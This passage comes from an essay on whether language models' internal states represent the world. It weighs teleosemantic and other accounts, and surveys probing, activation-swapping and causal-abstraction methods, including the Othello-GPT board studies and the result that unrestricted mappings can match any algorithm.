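| Peru | Chile | Peru | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
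| Chile | Chile | Peru | Right | Right | Wrong |

A critic could go further and deny that fine-tuning changes the content of a model's states. According to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a model that learns to answer questions is still learning to predict tokens, so any beliefs it had would be about correlations between tokens. But Williams's argument about fine-tuning depends on why training rewards some tokens and not others, which this objection overlooks. Similarly, a monkey's alarm call is only a sound, but natural selection favoured it because it warned other monkeys about predators.

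### What does training select for?

The two sides agree that pre-training rewards accurate predictions of text and that fine-tuning rewards answers people prefer. They disagree about what gives a state its function. Coelho Mollo and Millière attribute it to the facts that shaped the text and the ratings, whereas the ICML paper attributes it to the text and people's beliefs.

One way to decide is to vary the facts and the beliefs separately. If a rater believes that the town is in Chile, the answer "Chile" earns the same reward whether or not it is true:

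$$P(\text{reward}\mid \text{answer},\,\text{belief},\,\text{fact}) = P(\text{reward}\mid \text{answer},\,\text{belief})$$

The monkeys gain nothing by running into the trees if the caller wrongly believes there is a leopard. Their benefit depends on the leopard itself, while the model's reward depends on the fact only through the rater's belief. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, makes the related objection that teleosemantics became credible as a theory of animals that evolved to feed and flee, whereas language models depend on human raters for their connection to the world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people can freely alter both the training text and the ratings, so nothing guarantees that a model stays connected to the facts.

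Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the developers are also part of the selection process. If developers discover that their raters are wrong about a town, they will probably correct the ratings and train the model again. Facts can therefore affect which states survive training, even when no single reward depends on them directly. But this happens only if someone notices the mistake, and it makes the states' content depend partly on the developers' aims. That is closer to Suárez's view, on which people's purposes give a source its target, than to an account that relies on training alone.

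Coelho Mollo and Millière also regard traditional worries about the exact content of a state as misguided in a scientific theory. A biologist may not need to decide whether a frog's state means "fly" or "small dark thing", but whether a language model's states are about the world or about text determines which of its answers count as its own mistakes and which as accurate reproductions of human mistakes.

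The case that a model's states are about human beliefs is stronger when training relies only on ratings, but not all training does. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer robot models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from combinations of images, language and movement. Some of these models' states persist because they help the robot choose actions that succeed. If a state makes a robot reach for a cup that isn't there, the robot will fail to pick it up whatever anyone believes. For a base model such as Llama-2, the evidence favours the view that most states are about patterns in text, though some may be about location where the model uses finer detail than those patterns explain.

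The ICML paper argues that a system could understand things about the world without having states directed at the world. On this view, finding that a language model's states are only about text would not settle whether the model understands anything.

### Several theories and several kinds of state

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from different accounts of representation: a state must carry information, affect behaviour, support familiar kinds of reasoning, share the structure of its target and arise through selection. They argue that language models meet all five and conclude that the models represent the world.

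Some of Patel and Pavlick's evidence is harder to explain by simple word association than the map is. In one experiment, they showed GPT-3 grids of zeros with a single 1 and gave it a few examples describing the 1's position. After examples involving only north and east, the model could also identify south and west. It still succeeded when they rotated the grid so that the directions no longer had their usual meanings. It must have learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and it could apply that structure to something new.

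In another experiment, Musker and Pavlick asked GPT-4 whether various objects counted as a mop. Like human subjects, the model gave more weight to an object's physical form and what someone did with it than to why someone had made it. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that the model reasons about causes, although Musker and Pavlick are more cautious.

However, most of these findings come from different models, so they don't show that any one state meets all five conditions. Meeting the conditions also doesn't determine whether a state is about the world or only about text, because a state that tracks word patterns can carry information, affect behaviour and result from training. Goldstein and Levinstein say that the maps in Llama-2 suggest something beyond statistical association, but Barenholtz's results show that much of that structure can be recovered from associations alone.

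In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) starts from particular behaviours and gives conditions that are sufficient for representation, without claiming that they are necessary. A system represents a feature if one of its states carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it.

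Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the printers used. Someone who finds their way with the map relies on the information about the streets, so for them it represents the streets and not the ink. Someone who only uses it to mop up spilled milk relies on neither kind of information. Someone who holds it upside down will get lost again and again, but Yetman thinks it is still a map for them. So Yetman, unlike Shea, requires robust behaviour rather than success.

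When researchers change the activation of Llama-2's time neuron, the model names different decades. Yetman's conditions would support explaining this behaviour in terms of a representation of dates if the model handled dates robustly across many kinds of sentence. But handling dates this way can also be described as robustly continuing text about dates. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether the represented features belong to the world or to text, so the method can justify talk of representation without settling that question.

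The answer may differ between states within the same network. Mallory argues that language models contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats. Directions among the activations carry some contents, and distances between activations, which attention heads can compare, carry others. Some vehicles are purely nominal, like the arbitrary numbers that stand for tokens, while others have a structure that matches what they represent. A token's number is clearly about text, and so is the character count that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to predict line breaks, but other states in the same network could be about cities.

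### Do these theories assume what they should explain?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that the main theories can't explain how a system comes to represent anything. A word vector is what Wu calls a statistical encoding, a compressed record of patterns in data. Wu asks how a system gets from such encodings to states that are about something, that it uses according to what they are about, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards.

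According to Wu, each theory takes part of this for granted. In Dretske's theory, a state can acquire the function of indicating something during the learning period only if the system's architecture already allows it to play that role. Wu raises the same general objection to teleosemantics. The objection would be correct if training could select a state for the information it carries only in a system that already treated the state as information.

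But training doesn't seem to need this. A state can start to affect a network's output by accident, and training will strengthen that effect if it improves the output. Wu could answer that this explains only how useful encodings arise, because the standard of error must belong to the system, not to an observer. That requirement is demanding, since a monkey's leopard call is false when there is no leopard, even if no monkey ever finds out.

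Wu's objection is stronger against preference tuning, which works only because the raters already have beliefs about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this dependence and call the resulting states non-basic representations. Their account can explain how a language model gets content from people, but it needs a separate explanation of how people's own states came to have content.

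## How can researchers tell a relation the network uses from one that is merely there?

A network's activations are related to the world in countless ways, and the network uses only some of these relations. Accounts of representation that appeal to consumers, exploited structure or selection all depend on which of these relations the network uses. A list of activations doesn't show what later layers do with them, so researchers have to run tests, and different tests support different claims.

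The scheme from Baker and colleagues is a good way to sort these tests. For the Othello network, it gives four questions:

| Claim about a state | Kind of test | Question about the Othello network |
|---|---|---|
| It carries information | Look for a statistical link | Can any decoder, however complicated, recover the board? |
| The information is useful | Work out what the task requires | Does predicting legal moves depend on the board? |
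| The format is usable | Try a simple decoder | Can a weighted sum of activations recover the board? |
| The network uses it | Change the state | Do the predicted moves change to suit the new board? |

According to Baker and colleagues, tests of usefulness and format explain how a system could do its task, while tests of use explain how it actually does it. They illustrate the difference with the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain. Brain scans show that its activity carries information about whether someone is looking at a face. The evidence that the brain uses this information is that electrical stimulation of the region makes people see something like a face, and that damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

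Showing that a system uses a state leaves other questions open. Scientists have known for decades that a brain region called the optic tectum controls how a frog snaps at prey, but they still debate exactly what the region's activity represents and in what format.

### What a probe can show

Researchers can train a linear probe to tell nouns from verbs using a language model's activations for each word at one layer, without changing the model's weights. If the probe labels new words correctly, the activations carry information about word class in a form simple enough for a linear classifier to decode.

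This doesn't show that the model itself reads the information. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. Two hidden units are enough to see how this can happen. Suppose a network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computes

$$h_1 = a, \qquad h_2 = b, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_1 + 0\,h_2$$

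A probe can read $b$ off the second unit perfectly, but the output would be the same whatever $b$ was. Trained networks are rarely this simple, but they also carry information that their task doesn't need. Baker and colleagues mention an image network that learned only to sort objects into categories, but researchers could still read an object's pose off its middle layers.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If a linear probe fails, the information may be there in a format that the probe can't read.

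### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

A powerful enough probe might succeed because of what it learned from its own training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 possible labels, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might get label 17 wherever it appears. No rule of grammar helps, so the probe has to memorise each word's label.

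The selectivity of a probe is the difference between its two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the random task}$$

| Probe | Real task (%) | Random task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units is nearly as good at memorising random labels, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

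Selectivity is still a standard measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it looked like the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. The control assumes that success with random labels comes entirely from the probe, but the probe also depends on the activations, which usually reveal which word the model is reading. The probe needs this information to look up a memorised label.

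A control also rules out only the shortcut it was designed to test. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when researchers patched them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control tested for this shortcut by giving all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed the second control, so their predictions depended on more than position.

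The worry about training labels has also led to tests that use random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models further with such rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, so large improvements must draw on something the model already has. In one experiment, a model's score on arithmetic problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent, even though its practice questions were random tokens with only the instruction to solve a maths problem left intact. This method avoids giving away the answers, but it measures what further training can enable a model to do, not which of its states it uses now.

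### Swapping activations between inputs

To test whether the network uses a relation, researchers can erase some information from an activation, push the activation in a chosen direction, or replace part of it with the corresponding part from another input. Replacement has the advantage that the network produced the inserted values itself, so they are less likely to be ones it never encounters.

Geiger and colleagues call such a replacement an *interchange intervention*. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, $x + y + z$. One hypothesis is that it first adds $x$ and $y$, stores the result at some location, and then adds $z$. To test this, researchers run the network on (4, 5, 6), copy the activation at that location, and insert it while the network is processing (1, 2, 3). The output depends on what the location contributes:

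| What the network takes from the location | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| $x$ | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| $x + y$ | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| $y + z$ | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 |
| $x + y + z$ | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |

The hypothesis predicts 12, but a location that stored $y + z$ would also give 12, so this swap can't distinguish the two. Copying from (4, 5, 7) would distinguish them, because the hypothesis would still predict 12 while a location that stored $y + z$ would give 13. Researchers therefore need many swaps. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of them.

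The swap also separates use from correlation. Even if the activation at the location varies with $z$, the network doesn't use the location as a source of information about $z$ if copying the activation from another input never makes the network behave as if $z$ had that input's value.

The wider method is called *causal abstraction*. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, and match each variable in the algorithm to a location in the network. Then they check whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as swapping the activation at the matching location. If this holds for every swap, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, meaning that it leaves out most of the detail but describes the causes correctly.

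Geiger and colleagues tried this on two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothetical algorithm compares the sentences word by word, then phrase by phrase, and combines the results. A network built on the language model BERT answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly and partly matched the algorithm. A simpler network answered 46 per cent correctly and showed none of the algorithm's structure.

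### Scoring the swaps

Trained networks seldom match a simple algorithm perfectly, so researchers need a score. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{swaps where the output matches the algorithm's}}{\text{all swaps}}$$

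If the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction on 170 out of 200 swaps, the score is 85 per cent. How strong this evidence is depends on which swaps were tested. If the algorithm predicts no change in the output for 120 of them, a location that the network ignores would score 60 per cent, provided the network's original answers were correct. Swaps that should change the answer are therefore the most informative.

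Distributed alignment search can look for a variable that is spread across many units. It learns a rotation of the activation space so that a few of the new axes carry the variable, and researchers then swap only the values on those axes. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses this method to study how language models keep track of pronouns. It calls the input that researchers modify the *base* and the input they copy from the *source*.

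The search for a relation the network uses doesn't always succeed. In column addition, 27 + 15 requires carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for this kind of carry in two versions of a model that had received different post-training. The search used 1,024 pairs of problems to find axes along which swapping the values between the two problems would swap their carries. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer only 1.6 per cent of the time in one version and 12.5 per cent in the other. These low scores could mean that the models don't store a carry in this way or that the search missed it.

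*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses the term "what-then-where" for the strategy of choosing an algorithm before looking for it in the network. A perfect score means that every intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and the network. That is much weaker evidence that the network uses the algorithm if the search allows mappings between the two so complicated that almost any algorithm would fit.

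### Information, use and misrepresentation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding proposes a test for each condition, using both probes and interventions, and offers the conditions as components that different theories of representation can share, not as a complete definition.

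The test for information is a probe that succeeds on new inputs.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a relation by removing the information about it and checking whether the output gets worse. They will find it hard to tell when the information is gone, because nobody knows how the later layers read it. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers, and prefers small, linear ones. The intervention has to make the predictions of *every* plausible probe less certain, since the network might otherwise still read the information in a way that one probe can't detect.

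The output must also get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing the information about whether the subject is singular changes these to 50 per cent each, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its answer has changed, but it still treats the subject as singular.

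An intervention's side effects could produce a misleading result. An intervention meant to erase the distinction between singular and plural might also scramble the model's analysis of which noun is the subject. The model would then give "is" and "are" similar probabilities because of the scrambled analysis. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give roughly the same readings after the intervention as before it. Researchers can't check every property, so evidence of use is always a matter of degree.

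To test for misrepresentation, researchers correct the activation and see whether the output improves. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A possible explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, pushing the activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. If it doesn't, the mistake must have come from somewhere else.

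Yetman accepts versions of the conditions on information and use but rejects the one on misrepresentation. Yetman thinks that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so a list of conditions for diagnosing representation can leave misrepresentation out. Harding's test is still worth keeping for practical reasons, because it can distinguish a wrong state from a later step that mishandles a correct one. Llama's mistakes about months were of the later-step kind, since the sum was often right and the conversion wrong.

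Yetman also objects that Harding makes representation relative to a task, so the same activations could represent a property for one task and not for another. This is a fair objection to a general theory, but it matters less if the aim is to find a means of representation in Suárez's sense, because such a means is itself relative to an occasion.

### Five criteria for a truth probe

Several research groups have looked for a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, combine earlier proposals, including Harding's, into five criteria for judging such a probe:

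| Criterion | What it requires | Closest condition in Harding |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The probe works on new statements of the same kind | Information |
| Generalisation | It also works on other subjects | Information, more strictly |
| Selectivity | It withholds judgement when a statement is neither true nor false for the model | None |
| Manipulation | Moving activations along its direction changes the output predictably | Use |
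| Locality | The change mostly affects relevant words | Use, without side effects |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use "selectivity" in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang. They tested it with statements containing invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A model can't have learned whether this is true, but probes that had learned only the categories "true" and "false" often confidently assigned one of them to such statements. These probes may have been responding to something that usually accompanies truth.

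To test manipulation and locality together, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took unfinished statements such as "The city of Riga is in" and shifted the activation both ways along the supposed truth direction. They compared the effect on the correct ending, "Latvia", with that on a random ending of the same length. If both endings become more likely by the same amount, the direction is not specific to truth.

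They ran these tests on 16 models and three sets of statements, about cities, medicines and word meanings. Their own probe, which includes "neither" as a third category, had the largest specific effect on the models' outputs, at 0.439 on a standardised scale. An older probe scored 0.411 but was much worse at classifying statements and at generalising to new subjects. A direction can therefore affect a model's answers even when it is a poor guide to the property it is named after, which is a good reason not to rely on interventions alone.

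None of the five criteria corresponds to Harding's condition on misrepresentation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad do discuss the related difficulty that researchers train probes on labels that come from what people know. If a model had learned that Bissau is in Congo, a label based on a map would be the wrong one for finding out what the model's state represents.

### The first search for the Othello board

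The history of the Othello network shows how these tests work together. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network, which they named Othello-GPT, in *Emergent World Representations*. It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, since the four central squares are full from the start. Nobody gave it the rules, showed it a board or told it which squares are neighbours.

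One version of the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games made illegal predictions 5.17 per cent of the time. A third version, trained without the quarter of the game tree that begins with one of the opening moves, still had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

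They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty:

| Probe | Lowest error, untrained network (%) | Lowest error, trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear, with one hidden layer | 25.4 | 1.7 |

The untrained network is a control, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. If the nonlinear probe could work out the board from any record of the moves, it would have succeeded on the untrained network too. So training had produced information about the board, but apparently in a complicated format.

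To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe reported a different disc on one square, such as black instead of white on E6. They had to repeat this at several layers, because later layers also draw on earlier activations that still reflect the real game. If the network relies on this information, its predictions should be the legal moves on the edited board.

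Researchers score the network by counting its mistakes. If the edited board has eight legal moves, they take the network's top eight predictions and count both the legal moves it left out and the illegal ones it included. Editing reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.12. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network wasn't just recalling matching games.

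### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network again, this time asking whether each disc belonged to the player about to move:

| Labels for each square | Probe | Highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0 |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7 |
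| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6 |

The format was simple after all. The linear probes had failed because Li and colleagues asked them about colour. To see why this matters, suppose the network has a direction for "mine" and another for "yours":

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black disc | Mine | Yours |
| White disc | Yours | Mine |

A linear probe for black discs would have to treat "mine" as evidence for black on black's turns and against black on white's turns, which one fixed set of weights can't do. A nonlinear probe can, because its output can depend on whose turn it is. The nonlinear probe had been translating the network's description of the board into the researchers' description.

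The linear probe's 75 per cent accuracy also makes sense. On average, about 53 per cent of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours to the discs at random would be right about 76 per cent of the time.

The network labels discs as "mine" and "yours", which suits its task better than labelling them by colour. The rule for legal moves is the same for both players, so with these labels the network can use one procedure for both instead of the two it would need with colours.

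Nanda and colleagues also edited the board more simply, by adding a single vector to the activations. This reduced the average number of mistakes to 0.10. Erasing a disc led to an average of 0.02 mistakes, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

But the earlier, more complicated edits had worked nearly as well, so successful interventions did not show which description was right. This is because the same edit can fit both descriptions. On black's turn, changing E6 from white to black also changes it from "yours" to "mine". The case for the newer description is that its format is simpler and that it fits evidence about other parts of the network. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's previous moves and others only to the opponent's, so each head switches between black's and white's moves every turn.

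The early researchers were therefore right that the network used information about the board but wrong about which relation it relied on. If the network counts as a user, it represents the board through the relation between those directions and whether each disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. The directions also correspond to black and white, but reading a disc's color from them requires knowing whose turn it is.

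### Using the board in the endgame

Even this relation doesn't explain all of the network's predictions. If the network works out legal moves from the board state, it should finish computing the board state first. Nanda and colleagues checked this by comparing the earliest layer at which a probe could read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the top predictions were all legal. From about move 30, the predictions were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one at which the probe could read the full board, and this happened more often as the game went on.

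One possible explanation is that the network has shortcuts. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so information about whether a square is empty and what surrounds it may be enough. The network might also not need all 64 squares to be right, but Nanda and colleagues found similar trends when they relaxed this requirement.

Editing the network's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, with an average of only 0.112 mistakes. The network may have several circuits, some of which use the whole board and some of which don't. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual view that the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict moves. That view is probably right for much of the game but incomplete for the end.

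### Replications and harder tests

Several groups have confirmed the main finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the "mine" and "yours" code even in a one-layer network, and Freeborn published a small-scale replication. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the research with seven language model families, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that such models learn the board.

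*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a more demanding test, which trains an existing model a little more on randomly generated outputs and looks at how it extends them to new cases. In Othello, different orders of moves can lead to the same board. A model that learns new tasks in terms of the board should treat those games alike, even in a task it has never seen. The Othello models in the study predicted legal moves about 90 per cent of the time, but that accuracy alone can't show whether they group games by their boards. Like training with random rewards, this test measures what a model learns easily, so a model could fail it and still use a board to predict moves.

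*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) sets a stricter standard for behaviour. A model is *sound* if it never predicts an illegal continuation of a legal sequence, and researchers try to disprove this by searching for a counterexample. Othello-GPT isn't sound, since about one in 10,000 of its predictions was illegal in the original tests. But these errors are stronger evidence that its internal model is inaccurate than that it has no internal model. Counterexamples are also good cases for Harding's test. If correcting the board encoded in the activations makes the prediction legal, the network had misrepresented the position.

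*MetaOthello* (2026) reports that researchers are converging on a definition of a world model as an internal representation from which someone could reconstruct the hidden state behind the data, such as the board. Taken literally, this definition requires only that the information be present, so an internal state that the network does not use could satisfy it. The study also trains networks on variants of Othello whose rules turn the same list of moves into different boards. In ordinary Othello the moves determine the board, so an internal state that tracks one also carries information about the other. With two sets of rules, researchers can keep the moves the same, change the board, and see which of them the internal state follows.

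## Can the relation be pinned down when training, not a modeller, chose it?

An engineer who works out a tower's height from a drawing can usually explain how they did it. If they say they compared the tower with a span of known length, we know which relation they used. The Othello network can only output moves, and nobody chose the relation between its states and the board, so researchers have to infer that relation from experiments. This is manageable when there are only two candidates, such as the board and the list of moves. But researchers can describe a network's activations in endless ways, and several descriptions may pass the same tests.

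### Matching any network to any algorithm

Swapping activations between inputs reveals causes as well as correlations, but researchers still have to decide what to swap. This usually means choosing a mapping that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, such as the rotation that distributed alignment search uses. The mapping has to be reversible so that researchers can convert the swapped values back into activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be simple.

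Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Countable inputs | The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless |
| No lost information | Different inputs produce different activations at every layer |
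| Reachable outputs | At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output |
| Enough room | The algorithm's steps fit into the network in the right order |
| Success | The network solves the task |

These assumptions are fairly weak. For example, all possible texts form an endless list, and language models seem able to produce every output in practice, although this can fail in theory.

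The network that adds three numbers shows roughly why the result holds. Inserting the stored value from (4, 5, 7) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should give 12 if the network first computes $x + y$, and 13 if it first computes $y + z$.

With an unrestricted mapping, researchers can get either answer. Every input has its own activation, so the mapping can label each activation with two parts, one for the stored value and one for everything else. Swapping the stored part creates a combination that no actual input has. The mapping must turn this combination back into an activation, and researchers can choose one that makes the network output 12 or one that makes it output 13. They would then be attributing to the network a result that comes from how they built the mapping.

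This is similar to Newman's objection that any collection with enough members can have any structure. Hilary Putnam and John Searle similarly argued that, on a naive account of computation, almost any physical object implements almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain that philosophers hoped to avoid this conclusion by also requiring the object's causal structure to match the program's. The theorem shows that even this requirement isn't enough if any mapping is allowed.

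### Algorithms in untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether they could find one. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million weights and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks the name of the person who receives the mango.

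Only the larger models learned this task. But with a complex enough mapping, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size, with random weights, scoring 100 per cent on the swaps. These models couldn't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can.

They found a similar pattern in a small network built to judge whether two pairs of items match, meaning that the items are the same in both pairs or different in both. A complex mapping scored over 80 per cent even before they trained the network. But for an algorithm that starts by copying the first item, every mapping scored about 50 per cent, probably because even the most complex one they tried wasn't complex enough.

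Two further results suggest that the high scores came from the mappings. First, the mapping scored poorly when the test sentences contained names it hadn't seen in its own training. Second, in the largest language model, the scores of linear mappings rose roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most complex mapping scored almost perfectly throughout the model's training.

### Misleading swaps with simple mappings

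Researchers could respond by allowing only linear mappings, but these can mislead too. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" involving two directions in a network's activation space. One varies with the input but has no effect on later layers, while the other would affect the output, but ordinary inputs never activate it.

Suppose that unit $d$ is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, that unit $s$ is always 0, and that the later layers respond only to $s$:

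| | $d$ | $s$ | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject | −1 | 0 | None |
| Plural subject | 1 | 0 | None |
| Singular, after swapping only $d$ | 1 | 0 | None |
| Singular, after swapping along the diagonal | 0 | 1 | The output changes |

A swap along the diagonal between $d$ and $s$ replaces the part of the activation that the two units share. This part is −0.5 in each unit for the singular subject and 0.5 for the plural, so swapping the plural value into the singular case adds 1 to both units. The output changes as if the network used $d$ to control its answer, but only the swap connects $d$ and $s$.

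Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such a swap isn't necessarily misleading, because a network's real representation may lie partly along directions that don't affect later layers. If $d$ and $s$ normally rose and fell together, for instance, the diagonal would be a reasonable description of what the network uses. This seems right, so researchers can't conclude that a swap is misleading just because it involves such a direction. They also need to know whether the network connects the two directions during normal processing.

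Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that the problem is wider than this dispute suggested, because the misleading connection can join two directions that are both active in normal use. They trained a mapping to find a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs ("the man is") and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman are"). The language model they studied has one direction that separates men from women and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Their mapping, which was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, connected the two, so swapping the subject's gender changed the verb.

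That rule is too strange for anyone to believe, but their other example is a rule that researchers had seriously proposed. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit additions right, and one hypothesis is that it stores whether to carry a 1. If so, inserting the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searching with rotations found no such carry, but searching with the slightly more flexible mapping did.

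Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions the mapping used. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so it can add without the supposed carry. They acknowledge that models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the result is strong evidence rather than proof.

They also moved activations to many points in the two dimensions. With the false carry, one direction separated the original inputs and an unrelated direction changed the outputs. They repeated this with a rule that the smaller language model does follow, that plural subjects take plural verbs. In that case, the original inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs. This check is useful because it compares the effect of an intervention with what the network does without one.

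### Which mappings should count?

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping can match to it, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation. Each mapping does let researchers control the network, even if the intervention is very complicated. This use of "implements" is reasonable, but it means that knowing a network implements an algorithm is not enough to show which relation the network relies on.

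One remedy is to allow only mappings that later layers can compute, because a state can carry information for a consumer only if the consumer can read it. This is one argument for linear mappings, since the next layer can easily calculate a weighted sum. But some networks use formats that a linear mapping would miss. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the direction of an activation stored which symbol it was, and its magnitude stored the symbol's position.

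The remedy also depends on how many layers remain. One layer can compute only fairly simple functions, but thirty can compute very complicated ones, so the remedy excludes little early in a deep network. A better test is what the later layers actually compute. This would exclude the false connection between gender and verbs, because no later layer makes it. Researchers then have to trace the processing, as they did when they found the attention heads that compare a line's length with its width.

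Another remedy is to prefer simple mappings. In the 2025 experiments, the complexity needed for a perfect match fell as the models trained, which suggests that simple mappings capture something that training produces. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler mapping. Researchers had the same problem with probes and never fully solved it.

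Simplicity matters for the algorithm as well. Suppose a network compares shapes correctly except that it treats one particular oval and circle as the same. The algorithm "check whether the shapes are the same" matches this network imperfectly. Adding "or are this oval and this circle" makes the match perfect, but under that algorithm the network has made no mistake. As Geiger and colleagues point out, we can say that the network misrepresents the shapes only if we sometimes prefer a simpler algorithm to a more accurate one. This is the disjunction problem again, and we can't solve it by choosing the algorithm that scores better on the swaps.

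They give more weight to predicting what a system will do in new cases. If a child compares shapes and faces by first checking whether each pair is the same, then a child who can tell up from down should also be able to compare arrows. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that locating a variable with a linear mapping helped predict how language models handled variants of a task, such as checking whether a price lies between two numbers in Turkish lira instead of dollars. Testing new cases seems the best of these remedies, because a mapping that only memorised the old cases will fail. Such tests also exposed the complex mappings that couldn't handle unfamiliar names.

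### Does there have to be one answer?

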